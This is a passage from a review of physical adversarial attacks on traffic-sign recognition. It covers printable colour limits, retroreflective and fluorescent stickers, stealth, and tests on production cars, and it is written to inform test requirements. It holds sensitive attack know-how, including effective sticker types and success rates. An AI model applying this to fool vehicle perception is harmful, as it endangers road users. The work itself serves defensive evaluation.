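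A penalty that small has almost no effect on the search. RP2's published objective doesn't weight the NPS separately, so the formula doesn't compensate for a long colour list. Distances above 1 make the penalty grow instead, and thirty distances of 1.2 would multiply to about 237. Yuan and Zhang saw little change in their attack when they varied the NPS weight, and a long colour list is one possible reason.

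RP2's version also doesn't weight colours by how much of the sticker they fill. Because R(δ) lists every colour once, an unprintable green adds the same amount to the score whether it fills one pixel or the whole patch. A patch with a hundred slightly different unprintable greens scores roughly a hundred times as high as a patch with only one of them.

Measuring only the distance to the nearest printable colour would avoid the first problem, because a longer list would then lower a colour's penalty only if it included a closer match.

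### How different do two colours look?

Distance between RGB values is a poor measure of visible difference. Adding 0.3 to the red value of pure green makes a barely visible change, but adding the same amount of red to mid-grey turns it dull pink. Both changes are the same distance under the NPS.

The standard alternative is a colour difference called CIEDE2000. It starts from coordinates that separate a colour's lightness from its position on two axes, green to red (a*) and blue to yellow (b*). The distance from neutral grey is the chroma,

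C* = √(a*² + b*²),

and the direction from grey is the hue. CIEDE2000 then corrects the distances, mainly because people notice a small shift more easily among greys than among vivid colours. A difference of about 1 is hard to see even side by side. By this measure, the step from pure green is about 2 and the step from mid-grey about 23.

CIEDE2000 measures how different two colours look to an average person. A camera's sensor responds to light somewhat differently, so two inks that look identical to a person can come out as different colours in a photograph. CIEDE2000 is still useful in a rule about stickers because anyone with the right instrument can measure it and get about the same answer. To predict how a sticker will appear to a particular car's camera, a tester needs photographs taken with that camera.

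### Measuring what a printer can do

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured the range of colours a printer could produce and restricted the attack algorithm to those colours. Printers limit the colours of any sticker in the same way, but the paper's success rates don't apply to traffic signs, because its decals are for the tops of vehicles seen from the air and most of the experiments use simulated images.

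The researchers printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and compared each scanned colour with the one they had requested. The median difference was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, and one colour in twenty differed by more than 24.9. Average chroma fell 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7. All 216 colours would have passed the clipping test, because each requested colour was a valid RGB value.

These numbers come from one printer and one material, and the scanner probably added some error. Better equipment might well reproduce colours more accurately. But a median error of 14.4 is far above the smallest colour difference people can see, so it is hard to defend the assumption that a patch will look the same on the sign as it did on the screen.

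The optimization set a hard limit on colour by replacing each colour in the patch with one from the palette, and a soft limit by using penalties based on CIEDE2000 to guide the search. The median distance from the patch's colours to the nearest reproducible colour was 8.0 with an ordinary palette of evenly spaced RGB colours and 0 with the measured palette.

### Does a printable palette weaken the attack?

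Fewer and duller colours should weaken an attack. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues optimized patches with the evenly spaced palette and with the measured one, keeping the 17 other recorded settings the same. They repeated each optimization from three random starting points and tested the resulting patches on 11 models, which were either object detectors or segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image.

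The table gives attack success rates. The size-matched control is a decal with an ordinary, unoptimized design. CLIPSeg is a segmentation model that takes a text description of the object, and it appears twice because the researchers tried two descriptions that worked on clean images. The table omits a third because the model found no vehicles with it even in those images.

| Model | Control | Evenly spaced palette | Measured palette | Clearly stronger palette |
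|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 (segmentation) | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% | Measured |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation) | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% | Measured |
| SegFormer-B2 (segmentation) | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | Measured |
| FCN-R50 (segmentation) | 1.2% | 18.7% | 21.3% | Unclear |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T (segmentation) | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | Unclear |
| UPerNet-Swin-T (segmentation) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | Unclear |
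| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% | Evenly spaced |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 37.0% | 53.6% | 41.4% | Evenly spaced |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% | Evenly spaced |
| FCOS (detector) | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% | Evenly spaced |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | Unclear |
| RetinaNet (detector) | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% | Unclear |

A difference is "clear" here if all three results for one palette are higher than all three for the other. With only three runs each, that is weak evidence, especially for SegFormer-B2, where both rates are tiny. The 77.5% for DeepLabv3 is also less impressive than it looks, because that model found only 27% of the vehicles in the clean images.

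Contrary to expectation, the measured palette helped the attack on three models and hurt it on three others. This is plausible because neither palette contains the other, so the measured one gave the algorithm some colours it otherwise lacked. The attacker also had white-box access only to SegFormer-B0 and RetinaNet, so success against the other models depended on how well the patch transferred.

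Simulation gives the evenly spaced palette an advantage in one respect, because it shows that patch in colours the printer can't produce. This experiment doesn't show how well the patch would work once printed. It might lose most of its effect or, given how unpredictable the other results are, very little.

Palette hardly matters on the detectors, because the optimized patches did only slightly more harm than the control. In one run per palette, the control's success rate was between a third and nine tenths of the optimized patch's, depending on the detector.

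In a separate comparison with smaller decals, the researchers restricted the palette, limited fine detail, favoured smooth areas and kept the patch close to an ordinary design. Together, these constraints cut the success rate on SegFormer-B0 from 4.2% to 0.1%. With them, the algorithm could choose only 378 values freely, down from 196,608. Because all of this changed at once, the comparison can't show how much of the drop in success was due to colour.

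### Which property of the palette matters?

Shrestha and colleagues first suspected that duller colours help by making the algorithm produce smoother patterns, which are better preserved when the camera is far away. They tested this on SegFormer-B0 with more palettes, changing one property at a time.

| What changed | Settings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average chroma, with 8 colours | 16.4, 32.8, 47.7, 58.6 | 10.3%, 15.1%, 14.6%, 14.2% |
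| Number of colours, at similar chroma | 3, 5, 8, 16, 32 | 11.0%, 11.9%, 15.1%, 10.7%, 12.6% |
| Hues only, with 8 colours | Three random sets | 3.5%, 11.3%, 13.6% |

The measured palette, with 8 colours and a chroma of 32.8, appears in both of the first two rows. More vivid colours worked no better or worse, and only the dullest palette clearly weakened the attack. The attack's strength showed no trend with the number of colours. It varied most when the hues changed but the number of colours, their lightness and their intended chroma stayed the same.

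So the suspicion was wrong, and the researchers don't offer another explanation. They ran each palette only once, on a single model, and consider differences below about 4 percentage points unreliable, but the gap between 3.5% and 13.6% is well above that.

If the same holds for road signs, a limit such as "at most eight colours" or "no vivid colours" is a poor guide to how much harm a sticker can do. The success of RP2's black and white stickers supports this. A colour limit therefore has to list the permitted colours, or define them precisely enough for others to reconstruct the list.

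### The physical test of the decal

To test whether the attack worked when printed, Shrestha and colleagues put the measured-palette decal on two die-cast model vehicles. They photographed each vehicle with and without the decal, scaling the camera distance to match the view from a real aircraft. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to altitudes within the simulated range. In all 21 of these pairs, the RetinaNet detector found the vehicle both with and without the decal, so the attack never succeeded.

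With zero successes in 21 attempts, the true success rate is at most 13.3% at 95% confidence. The simulated rate for views from almost directly above was 12.1%, which is below that limit. The test therefore can't show whether the decal stopped working once printed or worked just as well as in the simulation.

Even the 13.3% upper limit is probably too low, because it assumes 21 independent trials and the photographs came from only seven camera positions. If photographs from the same position always gave the same result, there would effectively be seven trials, and the limit would rise to about 35%. RetinaNet's simulated rate over all viewing angles was only about 5%, which a sample this small would usually miss.

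The decal did work once, in a photograph that the researchers say they left out of the calculation because the camera was too close, not because of the result. That seems fair, since they also left out the other two photographs taken at that distance, and the success fits their finding that the decal works better from low altitude.

The physical test also doesn't show how the palette affects segmentation models, where it had made the most difference. The one that Shrestha and colleagues tried located the model vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs, so they could not meaningfully measure an attack. They estimate that detecting a success rate of 12.1% would take on the order of 100 usable pairs.

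### What an RGB value leaves out

A measured chart records how each colour looks in one kind of light, from one direction, on one day. A glossy sticker of any colour can reflect the sun into the camera and appear almost white, even though its pattern is clearly visible from a few metres away. Matt material avoids most of this glare.

Inks also fade at different rates, so a sticker that matched the chart when new may not match it after a summer outdoors. A tester should measure the sticker again on the day of the test. Hingun and colleagues found that ordinary daylight also changes the recorded colours.

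Gloss and fading mostly get in the attacker's way. Some other materials give the attacker an effect that no printed colour could produce.

### Retroreflective stickers

A retroreflective material sends light back towards its source. Road signs use it so that they look bright to a driver whose headlights shine on them. Tiny glass beads or prisms inside the sheet return the light, and a coloured film on top gives the sheet its colour. The coefficient of retroreflection measures the strength of the retroreflection as the ratio of the surface's brightness to the light that falls on it.

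A sticker can match the sign by day and stand out at night. A paper sticker in exactly the sign's colour returns little of the headlights' beam, so it looks dark against the sign. A retroreflective sticker returns the light, but not necessarily with the same brightness or colour as the sign.

Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, studied attacks based on this difference. Each patch matched the colour of the area it covered, so the attack depended on headlights and worked mainly in the dark. They measured four materials, from a basic glass-bead sheet to the strongest prism sheets, and built a simulation from the measurements because ordinary rendering software doesn't support retroreflection. They then used an algorithm to choose the patches' positions and sizes, limiting each patch to a share of the rectangle around the sign. A share of 6.25%, for example,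 allows 45 square inches on a 24-by-30-inch speed limit sign.

Attacks with retroreflective patches succeeded at least 93.4% of the time in simulated drives at 35 metres, and at least 60% of the time against the sign recognition in two production cars from 2024. In a user study, people rated on a scale of 1 to 5 how unnatural the signs looked. Signs with retroreflective patches averaged 2.04 and clean signs 1.81, while those with earlier kinds of patch scored at least 3.69.

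A rule that a sticker must stay within some CIEDE2000 distance of the sign's own colour would allow these patches, since by day the distance is close to zero. Daylight tests would not detect the attack. A night test might not detect it either if the lamp is to one side of the camera, because the patches reflect the light back to the lamp and not to the camera.

Tsuruoka and colleagues also propose a defence that puts one polarizing filter on the light source and another on the camera. It stopped at least 75% of attacks that used prism sheets on stop and speed limit signs. It needs no extra computation, but a manufacturer would have to change the car's hardware.

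A tester can specify the material precisely, because industry standards divide retroreflective sheeting into types and specify how to measure its coefficient of retroreflection. The threat model could exclude retroreflective stickers or permit them up to a stated type. Excluding them simplifies the test, but the materials are sold openly, so an attacker could still use them.

### Fluorescent ink and infrared light

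Fluorescent ink absorbs light at one wavelength and emits it at a longer one. *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a fluorescent ink that is transparent in ordinary light and glows under an ultraviolet lamp, whose light people can't see. In low light, the attacks made systems misread a sign or report a false one at least 98.31% of the time, and hid a real sign at least 87.81% of the time. The researchers tested ten models in digital and physical settings, and report that five common defences did little to help.

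An RGB value can't describe such an ink because its colour depends on light that people can't see. A full description needs the ink's absorption and emission curves across wavelengths, and the share of absorbed photons it re-emits. A colour chart measured under an ordinary lamp would show the ink as blank.

The attacker also controls some of the light, so lighting belongs partly to the allowed set and partly to the test conditions. Yuan and colleagues assume the attacker can place a lamp by the road or carry one in another car, and switch it on for a particular victim. Anyone who permits fluorescent ink in a threat model therefore has to state whether the attacker may also bring a lamp, because the near-perfect success rates don't apply without one.

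*FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink for a different kind of attack, a backdoor. The attacker adds doctored examples to a model's training data so that the model learns to make a mistake whenever a trigger is present, in this case a glowing mark that resembles graffiti. The attack's success depends on access to the training process, and no limit on sticker colour addresses that.

Infrared attacks use light instead of ink. In outdoor tests for *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, near-infrared light changed how the sign appeared on camera, and the average success rate was over 90% at almost all camera positions across the lane. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such attacks are easy to counter because many cameras have a filter that blocks infrared. A car's vulnerability then depends mostly on its camera, and a requirement for stickers can leave infrared lamps to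 a separate test.

### A colour limit that someone can check

Of the three constraints called printability, only a measured gamut gives a tester something definite to check on a finished sticker, since clipping rules out almost nothing and the NPS is only a soft penalty. A usable limit would name the printer, inks and material, list the colours measured from a printed chart, and state a tolerance. For example, it could require every printed area of the sticker to match some colour on the chart to within a CIEDE2000 difference of 5 under standard daylight.

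The tolerance of 5 is only an example, and the right value depends on the chart. A printer can produce colours between those on the chart. If the measured colours are far apart, a tight tolerance would wrongly exclude these intermediate colours, while a loose one would admit colours the printer can't produce. Printing a chart with more colours makes a tight tolerance workable.

The tester should apply the limit to the finished sticker rather than the image file, because the two can differ in colour. In Shrestha and colleagues' chart, half of the colours came out more than 14 units from those requested. The attack algorithm should also use the measured colours, as theirs did, so that the patch it optimizes is close to the one on the sign.

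A limit on daylight colour should also state whether the surface is matt or glossy, and whether the attacker may use fluorescent ink or retroreflective sheeting, and if so, which type of sheeting. Night tests also need a stated level of light on the sign. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* took this level from a headlight regulation, ECE R112, which allows at most about 22 lux at a height of 2 metres and a distance of 9 metres.

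Naming one printer makes the test repeatable, but it doesn't restrict a real attacker, who can buy a better printer or cut shapes from coloured vinyl. A tester could allow for this by combining the colour charts of several printers and adding the colours of common vinyl sheets. Another laboratory could still print, measure and compare the combined list.

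## Must the sticker look harmless to people?

A tester can check a sticker's area, position and colours with instruments. Many attack papers also require that the sticker not arouse suspicion, which depends on human judgement. The reasoning is that someone will remove a sticker that looks like an attack, so a realistic attacker has to make it look harmless.

A sticker can look harmless in two ways. People may see it but think nothing of it, as intended with graffiti shapes and natural-looking pictures, or they may not notice it at all, as intended with patches along the sign's edge and low-contrast changes.

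### Stickers that people see and ignore

Some of the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on stop signs imitate graffiti, in the style of "Love Stop Hate" stickers. Fortune's *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self Driving Cars* (2017) noted that many urban drivers know those stickers.

Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, imitate damage instead. They trained a generative model on clean and damaged signs to add cracks, rust, peeling paint or dirt to a picture of a sign. A list of numbers controls how the damage looks, and the attack adjusts those numbers until the classifier misreads the sign. An area limit doesn't suit this kind of attack well, because dirt and fading can spread over the whole sign face.

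Requiring stickers to look like ordinary vandalism may not restrict an attacker much. In the road test by Bayzidi and colleagues, ordinary stickers did more harm than optimized ones. Etim and Szefer report that a well-placed plain black or white sticker could make their classifier give a wrong answer with up to 90% confidence.

### Natural-looking pictures on a small test car

A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a neural network that learns to turn a list of numbers into a realistic picture. An attacker can adjust this list instead of the pixels, so that every patch they try still looks something like a dog or a bird. The allowed patches are then those the network can produce, and nobody can tell whether a patch is one of them by measuring its size and colours.

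In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) printed patches of this kind and tested them on a Quanser QCar, a small research vehicle with its own camera and computer. They made three patches, starting from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. They optimized them against one version of the YOLOv5 detector and tested them against a smaller version running on the car.

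The camera viewed a printed stop sign from five distances between 30 and 90 cm, with patches of three sizes at three positions on the sign. For each combination, the car and the sign stood still for 15 seconds while the detector recorded its confidence score for a stop sign. At 30 cm, the three sizes covered 6.3%, 10.7% and 14.2% of the camera image (not of the sign face).

The researchers repeated all of these tests with plain white and black squares. The table shows how much the large patches changed the detector's confidence, averaged over the three positions. The last column is also averaged over the three natural-looking patches.

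| Distance | Confidence without a patch | White square | Black square | Natural-looking patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 38 cm | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.30 |
| 45 cm | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| 60 cm | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| 90 cm | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

At 30 cm the pattern clearly helped. The small natural-looking patches lowered the confidence by 0.13 to 0.22, while small plain squares didn't lower it at all. With large patches, the plain squares had roughly 70% of the effect. At 60 and 90 cm, one of the plain squares lowered the confidence more than any of the natural-looking patches.

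The experiment provides little evidence of how often a car would miss the sign, because it measured confidence rather than missed detections. The lowest confidence in the averaged results, with a large patch at 38 cm, was still 0.40. The averages also don't show how the patch's position affected confidence. The researchers didn't ask anyone whether the patches looked natural on a stop sign.

### Patches along the edge

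Ji and colleagues object that a natural-looking patch, such as a picture of a peacock, may still look odd on a stop sign. Their method, TSEP-Attack, confines the patch to a ring along the sign's edge. They assume, but didn't test, that drivers reading a sign quickly look at the digits or the arrow, and so notice changes there much sooner than changes at the edge.

To make the mask, a segmentation model traces the sign in the photograph, and the software keeps only the outermost contour. It then draws a ring whose width is 4% of the shorter side of the image. A generator network fills the ring, starting from a blend of textures sampled from the same part of the sign.

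A thin ring can still cover a large area. On a round sign that spans 80% of the image's width, a ring just inside the edge with a thickness of 4% of the image's width covers about 10% of the image and 19% of the sign face. REAP's 10-inch patch covers about half that share of a 36-inch stop sign's face. Wider rings fooled the classifier more often, but Ji and colleagues chose 4% as a compromise between success and concealment.

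The attack was tested on 265 images of 53 types of sign, with white-box access to four classifiers. Its best success rate during 100 rounds of training was between 80% and 92%, depending on the classifier.

For the physical test, the researchers printed pictures of signs with the patches already on them on A4 paper, then photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, at angles of up to 15°. The patches fooled the classifier used to optimize them 78.3% of the time, and the three other classifiers 43.3% to 51.7% of the time. These rates may be too high, because the researchers printed the examples that had transferred best in the digital tests. A4 paper is 21 cm wide, so from 1.5 metres the picture looks no larger than a 60 cm sign about 4 metres away. Because the sign and patch were printed together, the test can't show whether a printed ring would blend in with a real sign's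 surface.

The evidence that people would overlook the ring is weaker still, since it consists only of image statistics. One of them, structural similarity (SSIM), is 1 for identical images. The edge patch scored 0.929, but the conspicuous square patch of Brown and colleagues scored 0.959. The square probably scored higher because it covered only 3.5% of the image and left the rest unchanged. A high SSIM doesn't mean people will overlook a sticker.

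The colour limit is also loose. Its threshold is a colour difference of 12, and differences from 10 to 49 are clearly noticeable on the scale that Ji and colleagues quote.

### Changes too faint to see

In low-contrast patches, each pixel's change is again limited to ε within the area the patch covers. This limit is hard to keep in print because a printer and a camera can easily distort colours by more than ε.

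Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, dealt with this by including the printer and the camera in the optimization. At each step they printed the image, photographed the print and ran the classifier on the photograph. They couldn't calculate a gradient through the printer, so for that calculation alone they treated the photograph as the digital image plus a constant. This works fairly well because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, so the gradient usually points the right way even if its size is wrong.

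The first attacks spread faint changes over whole images. The classifier recognized five of six unaltered printed photographs. When each pixel could change by up to 4 levels out of 255, it still recognized three of the six after an attack computed purely on a computer, but none after the attack with the printer in the loop.

Xu and colleagues tested patches only in CARLA, a driving simulator. They altered a painting displayed in 20 street scenes and used average precision, a score from 0% to 100%, to measure how well a detector found vehicles and pedestrians.

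| Largest change per pixel, in levels out of 255 | Average precision |
|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered painting) | 43.3% |
| 2 | 33.2% |
| 4 | 17.1% |
| 8 | 4.2% |
| No limit | 0% |

A change of at most 3% of the colour range was therefore nearly as harmful as an unlimited one. This result may not hold for road signs. The attack didn't average over viewpoints, which the researchers leave to future work. Street lighting also reduces contrast. If it removes 60% of the contrast, a change of 8 levels reaches the camera as about 3. The researchers judged the changes imperceptible themselves, without a user study.

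Later work also takes into account where in an image people are least likely to notice a change. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, place the patch where the following sum over its pixels is largest:

Σ J / S, with S = 1 / (σ + λ).

J measures how much a pixel's surroundings influence the classifier, and S measures how easily people notice a change there. σ is large where neighbouring pixels vary a lot, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method therefore favours busy textures. Dutta and Zhang report that in tests on digital images, their patches were much less visible than those of earlier methods.

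The formula may also explain why such a patch is hard to hide on a road sign. Most of a sign is plain red, white or blue, where σ is close to zero and people easily notice small changes.

### Do drivers notice?

There is little evidence about whether people notice adversarial stickers on real signs. The closest is a user study by Tsuruoka and colleagues, in which participants rated signs with earlier kinds of patch as much more unnatural than clean signs. People can evidently tell the difference when asked to judge.

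*Generating Naturalistic Adversarial Patch Using Generative AI for Robustness Evaluation*, by Sya’ban, Rinaldi and Rahardjo, used a GAN to turn hand-drawn doodles into adversarial patches for Indonesian signs. In a survey of only 24 people, the adversarial patches had an average naturalness score of 32.6%, compared with 43.1% for the original doodles. The most effective patches consistently scored lowest, which suggests a trade-off between naturalness and effectiveness. But the original doodles also scored low, so the optimization was not the main reason the signs looked unnatural.

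*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a larger study, describes an attack that generates fake signs, which a camera system reads as traffic signs but most people don't. Of 121 participants, 41% thought its images were likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12% to 18% for three earlier attacks. In a further test, the researchers removed one feature at a time from generated stop signs. Without the text, people recognized a stop sign in 19% of cases and the detector did in 82%. Without the usual shape, the figures were 35% and 62%. People seem to rely more on the text and detectors more on the outline, which gives some support to the assumption behind edge patches, though the test didn't measure whether people notice a sticker on a sign.

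Participants looking for something odd will probably notice more than a driver does. In a user study for *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), the takeover rate was 80% with a printed patch, but the researchers had asked people to watch for abnormal scenes that would make them take control of the car. On the road, drivers can miss much larger changes. *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss* found that even drivers with normal sight sometimes missed a change in the scene that happened while they were looking the other way.

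*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether people can tell that an image has been altered, has each participant rate 50 real images, 50 altered ones and six that check whether they are paying attention. The real images are needed because someone who calls everything altered would otherwise appear to spot every patch. A similar test for traffic signs could show people clean, vandalized and attacked signs during a simulated drive and ask about them afterwards. It should include road crews as well as drivers, because crews decide which stickers to remove.

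### Should a requirement leave out conspicuous stickers?

One argument for excluding conspicuous stickers from a vehicle requirement is that someone will remove them. Ji and colleagues argue that a sticker has to stay on the sign for a long time and that one covering the symbol can hardly go unnoticed. Hingun and colleagues also consider large patches less of a threat because they are visible. Another argument is that an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed could steal the sign instead, and nobody expects a camera to read a missing sign.

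The opposing position is that a sticker works until someone removes it. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 50 metres to a sign in 3.6 seconds, which is too little time for a road crew to remove the sticker. The comparison with theft is also weaker than it looks, because a missing stop sign endangers human drivers too, which gives them a reason to report it. Drivers may notice a garish sticker but have no reason to report it if they can still read the sign.

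The second position seems stronger for a requirement on individual cars. Quick removal reduces the number of cars that pass the sticker, but it doesn't protect those that do. An attentive driver could correct the car's mistake, but only after noticing the mistake itself, not just the sticker. If a requirement has to exclude some stickers, it would make more sense to exclude those that prevent people from reading the sign than those that look suspicious.

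Removal times would still show how much conspicuousness reduces the total harm. If V cars a day depend on the sign, the sticker stays up for T days and it works on a share s of approaches, the expected number of misreadings is

V × T × s.

Suppose that 2,000 such cars pass each day. A conspicuous sticker that always works and lasts one day causes 2,000 misreadings. A discreet one that works half the time and lasts 60 days causes 60,000. If removal times differ this much, testers should prioritize discreet stickers. If both kinds stay up for months, the argument for excluding conspicuous ones fails. Even if conspicuous stickers are removed sooner, a crew would have to take this one down within about 7 minutes to limit misreadings to 10.

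Ji and colleagues give no removal times. Maintenance records alone wouldn't show how long stickers stay up, because a record that begins with a report leaves out the time before it, and stickers that nobody reports are never recorded. Repeated images from cars that pass the same signs every day could show roughly when each sticker appeared and disappeared. Researchers would need to follow each sticker from its first appearance and compare conspicuous and discreet ones on similar signs and roads. A survey on a single day would over-represent long-lasting stickers. If half of all stickers last one day and the other half last 99 days, about 99% of those visible on any given day are 99-day stickers.

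## Do results at a given size hold for printed signs and production cars?

Most of the success rates behind proposed size limits were measured on research models, and many were measured with stickers added to images digitally. At the same size, the success rate can be much higher or lower when the sticker is printed, tested on a different network or tested against a car's full software.

### The 2017 dispute over detectors

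Eykholt and colleagues first demonstrated RP2 on classifiers, using images they had already cropped to the sign. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same images and videos. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the paper's pictures. In the videos, they found signs with posters or stickers about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues saw no need for a significance test because they thought the effect was so strong.

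They suggested several reasons. Close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the RP2 patterns had been exposed to little of either. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes rarely fit exactly, so the pattern is shifted and rescaled by the time the detector labels the sign. The RP2 classifiers used images of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas each YOLO prediction uses at least four times as many pixels. Detectors also use the sign's surroundings.

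Lu and colleagues didn't test these reasons separately. The stickers may simply not have transferred to YOLO, because RP2 had optimized them against two small classifiers. Lu and colleagues' claim was also narrower than their title suggests. They accepted that a physical pattern might fool a detector, but said there was no evidence yet that anyone had made one.

The evidence arrived within months. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, described a video in which YOLO found a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close. The full results came from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They replaced RP2's attack term with

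J = max over all cells s and boxes b of P(stop sign | s, b),

the highest probability that YOLO gives to a stop sign anywhere in the image. Pushing this below the detection threshold hides the sign. The algorithm also moved and rotated the sign at random during optimization, because the first patterns failed as soon as the sign changed position.

The detector version of RP2 also changed which perturbations were allowed. It replaced RP2's size penalty with a total variation penalty, to which a large block of strong colour adds little. One mask covered the whole octagon, and the other was two rectangles at the top and bottom of the sign. The 2018 result therefore showed that stickers could hide a sign from a detector, but not that the original stickers could do so.

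The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the stop sign. The algorithm had white-box access to YOLO only.

| Detector and setting | Poster over the whole sign | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

With the same sticker design, the miss rate ranged from 18.9% to 85.0%, depending on the place and the detector. These figures may overstate the attack's effect, because no miss rate is given for a clean sign under the same conditions. This matters most for Faster R-CNN, which counted a detection only at a confidence of 80% or more. The camera also started only 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign.

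Eykholt and colleagues argued that a car would act on the majority of its predictions. If so, missing the sign in 63.5% of the 230 outdoor frames would be enough for the attack to succeed. But a car that stores a sign after a brief sighting could still register it from the other 84 frames, in which YOLO detected the sign. Some of those detections may have come too late to help, because YOLO detected the sign especially often once the stickers had started to leave the camera's view.

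### What printing and lighting change

*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh) compared a printed patch with a digital copy in the same indoor scene, which held six target objects, including a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket. The patch stood near the objects without covering them and was meant to stop YOLOv3 from detecting any of them. The researchers printed it on ordinary paper and changed one condition at a time.

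| What changed | Printed patch | Digital patch |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Larger patches hid more objects | Same trend, stronger effect |
| Rotation | Worked up to about 40° of tilt, but failed beyond 20° of rotation in the image | Same limits, stronger effect |
| Brightness | Lost its effect when the image was overexposed | Hardly changed |
| Hue of the light | Failed across a wide range of hues | Only slight disturbances |

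The patch also worked better close to an object, and in the digital tests it lost its effect about 400 pixels away. These results provide little evidence about stickers on the sign itself.

The study's most quoted result, a discrepancy of up to 64% between printed and digital patches, comes from the hue test. The researchers lit the scene with a coloured lamp, then trained a small neural network to find the digital colour settings that best reproduced the photograph. YOLOv3 scored a mean average precision of 0.40 with the printed patch and 0.14 with the digital one, where a lower score means a stronger attack. The difference is about 64% of the higher score, which doesn't mean that 64% of printed patches fail.

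Saturated coloured light is unusual on a road. Overexposure is more realistic, but the researchers produced it by fixing the camera's exposure time, which a car's camera normally adjusts automatically. They also tested household objects rather than traffic signs. Still, where the printed and digital results differed, the digital patch generally looked stronger, as it did in REAP's test with patches pasted onto artificial signs at full contrast.

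These errors mainly affect optimized patterns. A plain sticker that covers the 3 on a 30 km/h sign still covers it in coloured light, and ordinary stickers severely impaired sign recognition in the Volkswagen field test. Simulations are therefore likely to predict the effect of covering a symbol more accurately than the effect of an optimized pattern.

### An attempt to reproduce GRAPHITE

Security analysts rate a threat by combining its likelihood and impact, and an attack that few people could carry out is less likely. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined how hard it would be to carry out GRAPHITE, the attack that searches for a small mask as well as a pattern. They wrote their own version of the white-box attack from the published description and public code, using the same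 type of classifier and ten types of German sign.

The original description of the attack left out several settings, and the replicators had to fix faults in the public code. Their version then worked in 75.37% of simulated views, close to the original's 77.53%. The rate fell to 54.97% when they used a different set of transformations, and they suspect that the attack partly overfits to its default ones.

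In further digital tests, brightening the image cut the patches' success rate from 70% to 35%, and a strong change of perspective cut it to 23%. With all the changes combined, it was between 7% and 18%. These are targeted success rates, so they don't count any other wrong answers.

Hamon and Junklewitz printed patches on A4 paper and attached them to a real European stop sign in a laboratory. The attack was fairly robust to changes in lighting, but a small change in the camera's angle could make it fail. They never found a reliable way to produce working patches. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, had reported success in nearly all of their photographs. Hamon and Junklewitz had limited time and tried only the white-box version of the attack, which may account for part of the difference.

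Hamon and Junklewitz conclude that this kind of attack would need substantial resources and knowledge on a real road, which for now should lower its threat rating. That is reasonable for GRAPHITE, but not for stickers in general. They also mention that altering a sign at random might have a similar effect. If so, an attacker doesn't need GRAPHITE, and the difficulty of using it is a poor guide to how often a car will meet a harmful sticker. The effort may also be needed only once, since other people could print a patch that already works. A low feasibility rating is therefore a weak reason to set a looser limit on sticker size.

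### Four production cars

Wang and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They do not name the exact models, but say the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the four cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limits.

The researchers reproduced three attacks that use stickers to hide a sign: the detector version of RP2 and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. Because they had no access to the cars' models, they optimized each attack against two substitutes, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. For each combination of car, sign, attack and substitute model, they drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

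| Car | Sign | Combinations that worked | Does the car remember a sign it has seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

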